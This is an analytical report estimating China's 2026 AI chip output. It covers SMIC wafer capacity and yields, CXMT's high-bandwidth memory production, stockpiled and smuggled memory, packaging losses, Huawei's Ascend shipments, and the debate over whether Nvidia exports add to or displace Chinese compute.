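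Equipment imports would be a good early sign of new capacity if analysts could tell what came in and where it went. Customs data record the country a machine was shipped from, and American toolmakers now build many of their machines in Southeast Asia. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* (2026), a repost of a Nikkei Asia analysis, reports that in 2025 China imported only about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly from the United States, but $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia. The three largest American toolmakers reported nearly $19 billion of revenue from China that year.

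Direct imports alone therefore capture about a tenth of what these companies earned. Adding all imports from Singapore and Malaysia brings the customs total to $11.1 billion, which is still $8 billion less than the companies earned. Some of that gap may be spare parts and servicing, which toolmakers count as revenue, and some machines probably came from factories in other countries. The companies' accounts measure the total better, but they cover equipment for every kind of chip.

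The declared buyer of a machine is also an unreliable guide to how it will be used. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, two SMIC fabs are linked by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One is under American sanctions and makes advanced dies, while the other officially makes older chips and can import many machines that the first can't. Some machines also go into storage, since Chinese companies tend to order years' worth of them before a new rule takes effect.

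### Who gets the wafers

Huawei, SMIC and the government decide what share of advanced wafers goes to AI dies, and they can change that share much faster than anyone can build a fab. In Grunewald's inputs, Huawei's AI dies take 37.5% of these wafers. At 60,000 wafers a month and a 47% yield, each additional ten percentage points adds about 2.7 million dies a year.

Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave AI dies a relatively low share because small phone dies yield better and make more business sense. They expect that share to rise, partly because TSMC can still make processors for Chinese phone makers that aren't under sanctions. They also believe that Huawei still gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

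Other AI chip designers compete for the same wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, depends on SMIC's N+2 process. Wafers that go to Cambricon reduce Huawei's output but still add to China's compute, so the split between the two companies matters less for a national forecast than the split between AI chips and phones. Zhao expects a severe shortage of foundry capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

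### What the yield reports measure

Published yields for SMIC's Ascend dies range from 20% to nearly 50%. Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* reported the 20% yield in 2024, when the chip had supposedly been in production for more than half a year. Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech, which saw only an extract posted on social media. Grunewald assumed an average of 47% for a forecast.

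The dates cast some doubt on the 20% report. Tom's Hardware, following SemiAnalysis, says SMIC only began to increase production of Ascend dies in the third quarter of 2024, and that Huawei's earlier dies came from TSMC. If so, the 20% yield reported in 2024 must come from very small volumes. But it is consistent with what SMIC could achieve on phone chips, since the same defect density would give a yield of about 72% for the Kirin 9020.

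Comparisons with TSMC are hard to use without a die size, because the ratio between two fabs' yields depends on it. The older Tom's Hardware report also says SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. Two fabs with 0.05 and 0.25 defects per square centimetre would yield 93% and 71% on a 137 mm² phone die. On a 665 mm² die they would yield 72% and 19%, so the worse fab's yield would be about a quarter of the better one's.

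The designer also partly decides which dies count as working. An AI die contains many copies of the same processing core, so Huawei can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Ascend 910B has fewer active cores than the original 910, and thinks the likely reason was either poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC. The formulas above count any die with a defect as unusable, so they understate the yield of dies with spare cores. They can also overstate yield, because some dies without defects run too slowly or use too much power to sell.

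The table shows how far apart the resulting estimates are. It assumes 80 dies per wafer where a source gives wafers and a yield.

| Estimate | Wafers a month for AI dies | Yield | Working dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, 2025 | not given | not given | 600,000 to 650,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 7,000 | 30% | 2.0 million |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | not given | not given | almost 2.5 million |
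| JP Morgan, 2026 | not given | not given | 800,000 to 850,000 |
| Grunewald's inputs | 22,500 | 47% | 10 million |

JP Morgan's figures, as reported by Tom's Hardware, cover Huawei dies made in Chinese fabs. At a 30% yield, making the number of dies it gives for 2025 would take only about 2,200 wafers a month. Grunewald's inputs, which use SemiAnalysis's forecast of capacity for 2026, give twelve times as many dies as JP Morgan expects for that year. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the difference between Grunewald's estimate and Morgan Stanley's lower one comes from Grunewald assuming more wafers, and the rest from assuming a higher yield. Better information about yields alone would therefore settle less of the disagreement than the attention given to yields suggests.

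### How yields improve

A fab's yield rises with experience. Engineers inspect failed dies, trace the faults to a machine or process step, and correct them. Common faults are the easiest to find, so defect density usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. Forecasters often assume it falls by a fixed percentage each year, or with each doubling of the number of wafers the fab has processed.

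Defect density is a better quantity to extrapolate than yield, because yield also depends on die size and can't go above 100%. If the reported yields of 20% and 30% are both right and a year and a half apart, defect density fell by a quarter in that time, from 0.242 to 0.181 per square centimetre. Another fall of a quarter would bring it to 0.136 in mid-2027, which means a yield of 41% for the 910C's die and 58% for a 400 mm² die.

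This projection depends heavily on the 2024 yield. If that yield was really 25%, defect density fell by only 13%, and the same method gives 35% for the large die in mid-2027. A yield of 47% for the large die also looks early under this method, since SMIC would reach it in 2028 even at the faster rate. The small die would already have yielded 48% at the end of 2025, but a forecaster who uses that figure also has to use 143 dies per wafer instead of 80.

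Moving to a new process can undo some of the progress on yield. The yield reports cover older dies, but Epoch expects the Ascend 950 to use SMIC's N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and found transistors packed slightly more densely than on TSMC's comparable N6 process. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest lines directly, so it uses older machines to build up fine patterns in several rounds. The narrowest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, 19% closer than in N+2, and seem to need a four-fold version of this technique, while N6 needs only a two-fold version. The extra steps raise costs and leave less room for alignment errors.

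If defect density on N+3 started at the level implied by the 20% report, the Ascend 950's dies would initially yield 38% instead of 48%. SMIC has been able to practise on phone dies, though, which are small enough to give acceptable yields while a process is immature. The teardown can't show how many of those dies SMIC discarded. Ahmad and Wagner expect the next process, N+4, to be harder to develop than N+3, with less margin for error.

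### How long a wafer takes

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs eight months to produce a 910C, including two for packaging and assembly. Comparing this total with TSMC's three months is misleading because TSMC's figure covers only the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that a TSMC wafer of this generation takes 90 to 100 days and advanced packaging another 30 to 60. SMIC therefore needs about six months for the wafer, compared with three at TSMC, and eight months for the whole chip, compared with four to five.

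The many patterning steps are one reason, but probably not the only one, since TSMC's first 7 nm processes also relied on the older lithography machines and didn't take nearly as long. Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better machines or run its fab less efficiently.

A slow fab can finish as many wafers a month as a fast one, as long as it has room for more unfinished wafers. But while capacity is growing, the delay between starting and finishing a wafer lowers each year's output. With an eight-month delay, the chips finished in 2027 come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027. If SMIC's capacity rises steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, it starts an average of about 58,000 wafers a month in that period, compared with 70,000 in 2027. A forecast that ignores the delay would overstate the year's output by about a fifth. Slow production also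 slows learning, because engineers wait longer to see whether a correction has worked.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC while SMIC's yields were poor. Patel and colleagues estimate that it got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies through proxy fabrication, in which a front company places the order and hides the real customer. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through a Chinese company called Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. If 70% of the dies worked, making 2.9 million good ones would take about 52,000 wafers at $9,700 each. SMIC would need 17 months to make as many good dies, using Morgan Stanley's figures of 7,000 wafers a month and a 30% yield.

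Analysts at first underestimated the importance of these dies. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* described Huawei's supply from TSMC as small compared with what SMIC was making. Less than a year later, SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

The stockpile also makes it very hard to work out SMIC's output from Huawei's sales. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together, these chips contain about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of all dies were lost in packaging, the TSMC stockpile was large enough to supply all of these chips, so Huawei could have shipped them without any Ascend dies from SMIC.

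SemiAnalysis believes SMIC made almost 2.5 million dies in 2025 alone. If that is right, Huawei started 2026 with more than 2 million dies left over. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites an IDC estimate that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Those accelerators would have needed at most 1.14 million dies, so Huawei could have taken them all from storage. We will learn little about SMIC's yields from Huawei's sales until Huawei has used up the old dies and has enough memory to use new ones as they arrive.

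## How far do memory and packaging limit the number of finished chips?

On the more generous estimates, Chinese fabs could make enough logic dies in 2026 for about five million Ascend chips. Huawei will finish far fewer, because most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little of it. Forecasters allow for this by taking a minimum:

*finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

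An Ascend 910C takes two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The packaging yield is the share of chips that work after a plant has joined these parts. The table shows how many 910Cs different supplies of each part would allow at a packaging yield of 70%.

| Parts available | Enough for | Finished 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million memory stacks | 250,000 chips | 175,000 |
| 7 million memory stacks | 875,000 chips | 613,000 |
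| 825,000 dies (middle of JP Morgan's range for 2026) | 413,000 chips | 289,000 |
| 9.4 million dies (Grunewald's median) | 4.7 million chips | 3.3 million |

With 2 million stacks, memory limits the number of finished chips under either die estimate. With 7 million, memory is the limit only if Chinese fabs make more than 1.75 million good dies, which Grunewald expects but JP Morgan does not.

Forecasters have to apply the rule separately to each kind of chip, because memory stacks aren't interchangeable. The smaller version of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT takes four 24 GB stacks, and Epoch AI says that the 16 GB stacks Huawei bought before the 2024 export controls don't fit it. The chip's design also affects how much compute a given number of stacks can support. Two million suitable stacks would make 350,000 950DTs, twice the number of 910Cs that the same number of stacks would make. Each 950DT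 is worth about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for a 910C, but the total compute would still be a third higher.

### How much HBM does CXMT make?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, which they thought would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 chips only if packaging never failed. A range of 175,000 to 200,000 is more realistic.

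Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, had better evidence because CXMT had since published its accounts to list its shares. Ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025. They concluded that only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT could process each month went to HBM at the end of 2025, and expected that number to reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026.

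CXMT's accounts show revenue of about $8.6 billion in 2025. If 1% of that came from HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch assumes for smuggled HBM, CXMT would have sold about 240,000 stacks of 24 GB. After packaging losses, those would be enough for fewer than 50,000 950DTs.

CXMT gets few usable stacks from each wafer because many memory dies are defective and some stacks built from working dies fail. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies work and 70% of the stacks succeed, so only about 25% of the memory on a wafer ends up in a usable stack. Taller stacks fail more often. If eight-layer stacks succeed 70% of the time and every layer adds the same risk, twelve-layer stacks succeed 59% of the time, and the overall yield falls to about 20%.

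Reports from October 2026 fit these assumptions. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two people who put CXMT's yield for HBM3E at 20 to 30%. SK Hynix, the market leader, gets about 70%. HBM3E is newer than the HBM3 that Wang and colleagues had in mind, so CXMT may be doing slightly better than they expected, although one of the sources said that its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production could begin in 2027.

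CXMT also has little commercial reason to switch more wafers to HBM. Ordinary memory is so scarce worldwide that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and an ordinary wafer holds more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer. CXMT's prospectus allocates RMB 29.5 billion of investment without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT to make more HBM anyway, so their forecast is partly a political judgement.

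Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) is much more optimistic, forecasting that CXMT will ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and HBM4, the next generation, in 2027. Its main evidence is CXMT's quarterly revenue, which rose from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion at the end of 2025. But hardly any of that revenue came from HBM, and CXMT's average prices rose by 63% and then 68% in the last two quarters of 2025, enough to multiply revenue by 2.7 on their own. High prices for ordinary memory are, if anything, a reason to expect CXMT to make less HBM.

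Grunewald's forecast falls between these views. He expected Chinese-made Ascends to supply about 80,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 270,000 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 70%, Huawei would need about 3 million memory stacks, from CXMT or elsewhere, to make that many chips.

The other domestic source is XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan. Epoch assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024 and that nobody has confirmed any production. The article also says no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume.

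### When does a memory wafer become a chip?

CXMT is projected to have 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, but its total for the year will be far below the 360,000 wafers that twelve months at that rate would give, for two reasons.

CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026. If its capacity rises steadily from 5,000, it averages 17,500 a month and starts 210,000 wafers that year. Epoch allows five months for wafers to become finished chips, so the chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. At 5,000 a month, the last five months of 2025 contribute 25,000 wafers. From January to July, the rate climbs from 5,000 to about 19,600, which adds 86,000. The total is 111,000, less than a third of the original 360,000.

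Epoch says that these two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four, rather than the 3.2 found here. A fourfold cut would leave 90,000 wafers, which makes sense if CXMT started very few in late 2025. A longer delay would also lower the total, to about 77,000 wafers if it were the eight months that Tom's Hardware gives for logic wafers.

We can estimate how many stacks each wafer yields by working backwards from Epoch's result. Epoch estimates that CXMT and XMC supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 950DTs with four stacks each. If a fifth of the packages fail, that takes 1.2 million stacks. Epoch allocates 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's to Huawei, which is about 94,000 wafers by the count above, so each wafer yields about 13 stacks. The table shows how many stacks all of CXMT's HBM wafers would produce at that rate, and how many they would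 produce if CXMT had SK Hynix's yield.

| How the forecaster treats 30,000 wafers a month | Wafers in 2026's chips | Stacks at a 25% yield | Stacks at a 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the rate for the whole year | 360,000 | 4.7 million | 13 million |
| As the rate at the end of the year | 210,000 | 2.7 million | 7.6 million |
| As the year-end rate, with a five-month delay | 111,000 | 1.4 million | 4.0 million |

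The highest of the six figures is nine times the lowest, although all six start from the same capacity. Forecasters who agree completely about CXMT's factories can therefore still disagree about how many Ascends Huawei can make. Memory wafers that arrive too late for 2026's chips go into 2027's, so a forecast that ignores the delay overstates output in 2026 and understates growth in 2027.

### The foreign stockpile

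In 2026 Huawei can still use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it bought before the US controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million between 2 December 2024, when the US announced the controls, and the compliance deadline on 31 December.

Epoch estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

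- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei used 7.6 million to make them.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 work.

The 280,000 is the difference between two large numbers, so small errors change it a lot. Huawei could make 150,000 more chips if it received 70% of the stacks, or 410,000 more if it received 90%. Changing the packaging yield to 70% or 90% has the same effects.

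The timing of the 13 million stacks' arrival also matters. Epoch assumes that Huawei and others accumulated them in the last few months of 2024. Patel and colleagues could instead be counting everything China had received up to then, in which case Huawei had put some of the stacks into chips earlier that year. Their own production figures are 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. If all of those chips used memory from the 13 million stacks, Huawei would have had enough left for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. That would explain why Patel and colleagues expected foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch expects Huawei to still be using it a year later.

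Epoch then accounts for smuggled memory. It assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving enough stockpiled HBM for another 150,000 in 2026. This raises the total from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch also expects newly smuggled HBM to supply 80,000 950DTs in 2026.

These figures come from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors accused of smuggling. Epoch treats their revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and attributes 80% of the memory to Huawei. At a packaging yield of 80%, the 80,000 chips correspond to about $180 million of such sales.

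The price is probably too low. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a Reuters report that HBM on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, $180 million would buy enough memory for only 27,000 chips. But the distributors may have charged less than the final buyer paid, since other middlemen also take a share.

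Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025. Wang and colleagues still believed in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were getting foreign HBM3 through third countries, partly in half-assembled products from which they remove the memory. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate speculative and treats it as a scenario.

### Chips without HBM

Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses the same logic dies as the 950DT but slower memory, which delivers 1.6 TB/s instead of 4.0 TB/s. Patel and colleagues had dismissed using slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

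Epoch thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, the kind used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and hardly any HBM when the 950PR entered mass production in early 2026.

Huawei and Tom's Hardware both call the 950PR's memory HBM, and Tom's Hardware says the card built on the chip carries 112 GB of it. Huawei hasn't said who makes the memory. The quantities fit better with Epoch's view that it is LPDDR. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which at 112 GB each would contain 84 million GB. CXMT's 111,000 wafers would yield only about 35 million GB of HBM. If the memory is LPDDR, the 950PRs would need at most about 3% of the wafers CXMT processes in a year.

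The 950PR's lower bandwidth matters most when a model generates its answer, where the chip can be at most 40% as fast as the 950DT. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt, and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

The 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is, however, in proportion to its computing power. At 8 bits, it can perform about 625 operations for each byte it fetches, compared with about 590 for an H100, and it has roughly half the H100's arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Patel and colleagues' dismissal therefore looks too sweeping, though a developer would still need twice as many chips, with the extra networking and power they require. Chinese companies could also use 950PRs to process prompts and their 1.5 million H20s, which have 4 TB/s each, to generate the answers.

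Because of the 950PR, a shortage of HBM no longer limits the output of every Chinese AI chip. A forecast that divides HBM supply by the number of stacks per chip will leave out the 950PR.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch adds up Huawei's chips by the source of their memory. The table converts each line to H100e using the chips' specifications, and the total is within 2% of Epoch's published figure of 880,000.

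| Memory | Chip | Number | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 | 411,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 867,000 | 1,152,000 |

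CXMT's HBM matters little for 2026, although it gets more attention than any other part of this forecast. If CXMT and XMC supplied none, Huawei's output would fall by 14%, compared with 22% if Huawei made only half of the planned 950PRs. CXMT matters much more in later years, when the stockpile is gone.

Epoch's estimate closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of Epoch's total comes from another report of Huawei's plans.

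IDC's estimate that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of the year is a better check. If all of those were 910Cs and 950PRs, Huawei has to ship another 608,000 of them in the second half to reach Epoch's figures. That looks easy to believe, since it is only slightly more than in the first half. But Huawei also has to ship 320,000 950DTs, which depends on a very fast start because the chip was not due for release until the last quarter.

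The die supply seems sufficient. At a packaging yield of 80%, 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds need about 2.7 million working dies. To make that many at the yields estimated earlier for these smaller dies (48 to 58%), SMIC would have to start about 3,000 wafers a month, less than half of what Morgan Stanley estimated it used for AI dies in 2025. However, JP Morgan's estimate of 800,000 to 850,000 dies would allow at most 340,000 finished chips. If JP Morgan is right, logic dies are the tighter limit on the 950 series and Epoch's total is much too high.

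### Packaging

Epoch includes packaging losses but assumes that Huawei's partners have enough capacity to package every set of parts. If they don't, its figures are upper limits.

A packaging failure usually wastes parts that worked. Huawei can lose two good logic dies and eight good stacks of HBM with each failed 910C, so raising the packaging yield from 70% to 80% gives 14% more chips from the same memory. Using fewer parts per chip also raises the yield. If the plant attaches each part correctly 98% of the time, a 910C with ten parts has an 82% chance of working, and a 950DT with two logic dies and four stacks has an 89% chance.

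Packaging may limit the number of finished chips less than memory does. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged ordinary chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls cover less of the equipment they need. Epoch considers packaging a Chinese strength. But experience with ordinary chips may not carry over fully to large AI chips, and Huawei plans to get most of its next performance gains from bigger packages, which are harder to make.

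The available capacity figures are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT aims to finish an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is a stack, the plant could supply only about 72,000 950DTs a year after packaging losses, which would be surprisingly few for an investment of at least $2.5 billion. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all 30,000 HBM wafers that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to start each month by then. A unit therefore seems much more likely to be a wafer.

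### Orders and prices

According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

DeepSeek's order could take an even larger share. Epoch assumes that Huawei ships the 96 GB version of the 950DT, but Huawei also lists a 144 GB version. Domestic HBM for 240,000 of the smaller version would supply only 160,000 of the larger one, even without the extra losses from taller stacks, so DeepSeek alone would use all of it.

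Neither calculation shows that Epoch's estimate is wrong. DeepSeek can't use the chips until it finishes the building, so Huawei will probably deliver many of them in 2027. An order also doesn't show how many chips a factory can make. An article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, apparently from before the chip's release, gives a production goal of about 100,000 chips. The source is weak, but if the goal was real and Huawei only just met it, Epoch's total for 2026 would be too high by 220,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e.

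Prices are better evidence of what is scarce. According to TrendForce, Huawei was quoting more than RMB 250,000 for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. The Straits Times puts the increase at 60% and says Huawei blamed tight component supply. A 950PR card cost just over RMB 80,000. Since both chips have the same logic dies, buyers were paying about three times as much mainly for the 950DT's faster memory.

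The price of the 950PR has also risen about 30% since the start of the year, even though the chip contains no HBM by Epoch's account. The rising price of ordinary memory may explain this. But if Huawei can get all the memory it needs for the 950PR and still can't meet demand, logic dies or packaging must already be limiting how many it makes.

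## Do domestic chips add to imports or replace them?

Chinese companies supply a fast-growing share of the AI chips sold in China, but a country's domestic share can rise while its total supply falls. Suppose a country imports 300 units of compute in one year and makes another 300. The next year it imports 20 and makes 500. Its domestic share rises from 50% to 96%, but its supply of new compute falls from 600 units to 520, so its stock still grows, but by less than the year before.

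Domestic chips mostly replaced imports in China in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give figures from the market research company IDC. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% to 678,000 chips, which implies about 1.2 million a year earlier. IDC's growth rates for GPUs and for other AI chips imply that total shipments rose only about 5%, from 1.9 million to 2.0 million. Nvidia's rivals, most of them Chinese, nearly doubled their shipments, but more than four fifths of that increase offset Nvidia's decline.

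### What the market shares measure

Estimates of Nvidia's share in China in 2026 range from zero to 34%. IDC gives the highest figure, 34% for the first half, and puts Huawei at 28%. The brokerage Bernstein, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), put the two companies at about 40% each in 2025 and expected Nvidia to fall to 8% and Huawei to rise to 50% in 2026. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, said in the spring that the company's share had reached zero, but Exame's *Nvidia zerou participação no mercado chinês de aceleradores de IA, diz CEO* (2026) notes that he meant only direct sales to Chinese customers.

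Of these, only IDC's figure has a clear unit, the number of chips. Bernstein's and TrendForce's percentages are quoted without a unit, so they could refer to chips, revenue or compute. TrendForce's "high-end" category may also leave out cheaper Nvidia cards that IDC counts. The analysts already disagreed about 2025. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts Nvidia's share that year at 55%, while Bernstein puts it at 40%.

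Chip counts alone don't show who supplied more compute. Huawei's 572,000 chips equal between 290,000 and 435,000 H100e, depending on the mix of 950PRs and 910Cs. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether it included smuggled ones. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they equal about 100,000 H100e. If one in ten was a smuggled B200, which is about the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, Nvidia's total is 260,000 H100e, close to the low end of Huawei's range.

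Shares of revenue have a different problem, because they change with prices. This year's price rise for the 950PR, for example, increases Huawei's share even if the company ships no extra chips. A forecaster therefore can't turn a market share into a growth rate without knowing the number and type of chips from each source.

### The dispute over imports

IFP argues that American chips add to China's total and do little to slow its chip industry. It says Chinese factories can't meet demand, so Huawei sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. It also says the Chinese government will guarantee customers for domestic chips through procurement rules and import restrictions, so chipmakers will keep expanding. As evidence, IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

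In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make in any one year until 2028 or 2029. His own assumptions support this, since his most generous case for Huawei has it making 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, equivalent to about 2 million H100s.

Huang argues that American companies keep their long-term influence by having the world's developers build on their technology, and that leaving China speeds up its drive for self-sufficiency. He said that giving up the Chinese market had "already largely backfired", according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*. American officials accepted a version of this argument when they allowed H200 sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they thought limited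 sales of an older chip could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

Nvidia's sales to China can slow Huawei's progress only if they take revenue that Huawei would have spent on better chips. They must also keep developers on CUDA, so that fewer people find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. And the Chinese government must be unable or unwilling to make up for both losses.

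Much of IFP's argument is compatible with Huang's. IFP is mainly concerned with the compute China gets in the next year or two, while lost customers and neglected software would hold Huawei back over a longer period.

### When Huawei has no chips left to sell

In the short run, the effect of imports depends on whether Chinese chipmakers could produce more if they had more customers. If they have already sold everything they can make, importing another 100,000 H200s adds about 100,000 H100e to the country's stock. Alibaba might buy H200s instead of Ascends, but another company would buy the Ascends.

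Huawei's price rises, up to 60% for the Ascend 950DT, suggest that this is the situation now. But a company with spare capacity also raises prices when its costs go up, and The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* attributes the increases mainly to the cost of smuggled and scarce memory. The price of the older 910C is better evidence. Epoch reports that Huawei makes this chip with memory bought before the 2024 controls, but the chip's price has still risen this year from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000.

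Reports about suppliers also suggest that demand for domestic chips exceeds supply. The Standard reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a small Chinese chip designer, doubled this year's shipments to ByteDance and gave it chips that Iluvatar had set aside for its own use. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

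Chinese buyers also don't treat domestic and foreign chips as interchangeable. At 110,000 yuan, a 910C costs about 145,000 yuan per H100e. CNA's figure of 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s comes to 750,000 yuan per H100e. The H200 price includes the rest of the server, but the whole server cost a third as much a year earlier, so the extra hardware can't explain a fivefold difference. Buyers are paying for something that H100e doesn't measure, probably software and reliability in training.

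The orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation card are more surprising, because Chinese companies want it for inference, the work that Huawei's chips do best. The card costs about as much as Huawei's 950PR and, if it is just under the export threshold, has only about 60% of the arithmetic speed. Companies have still ordered more than 6 million, three times the number of chips that all suppliers shipped to China in the first half of the year. Some have probably ordered more than they need because they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. But the companies either prefer Nvidia's software even for inference or can't get enough 950PRs, and in both cases the cards that arrive will mostly add to the total.

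Legal imports add less than one for one to the compute stock if they replace smuggled or rented chips. In one of its scenarios, IFP assumes that China would stop smuggling Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it could buy a version of them legally. If 20 of every 100 legally imported chips replaced smuggled ones, the stock would grow by 80. In the short run, this substitution probably offsets more of the gain from imports than any loss of Chinese output does.

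### Over several years

Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, imports can hurt it by limiting what it can charge. At September's prices, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would sell for about 187 billion yuan, or $28 billion. If foreign competition reduced those prices by a fifth, Huawei would lose $5.6 billion a year in revenue, more than two thirds of what SMIC invested in 2025.

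It is unclear how much more Huawei and its partners could produce with that money. Some of it would go to the middlemen who sell smuggled memory. The rest wouldn't buy the lithography machines that China can't import, or quickly fix CXMT's poor HBM yields. As long as these problems limit output, lost revenue should have a fairly small effect on production. It would matter more for designing chips and improving software, which mostly require engineers.

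The damage to Huawei's software would depend on what companies use the imported chips for. Since Chinese officials and developers want H200s mainly for training, these chips would take few inference customers from Huawei. But Huawei's software is weakest at training, and it will improve slowly there if nobody has to train with it. Large deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500 would compete with Huawei for inference as well.

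Huang's argument is weakest on government support. After banning the H20, Chinese officials drew up a list of approved suppliers that included Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia, according to a Financial Times report that BGR cites. Tom's Hardware reports that they also considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese chips too. Under such a rule, an import licence would create demand for Huawei's chips instead of reducing it.

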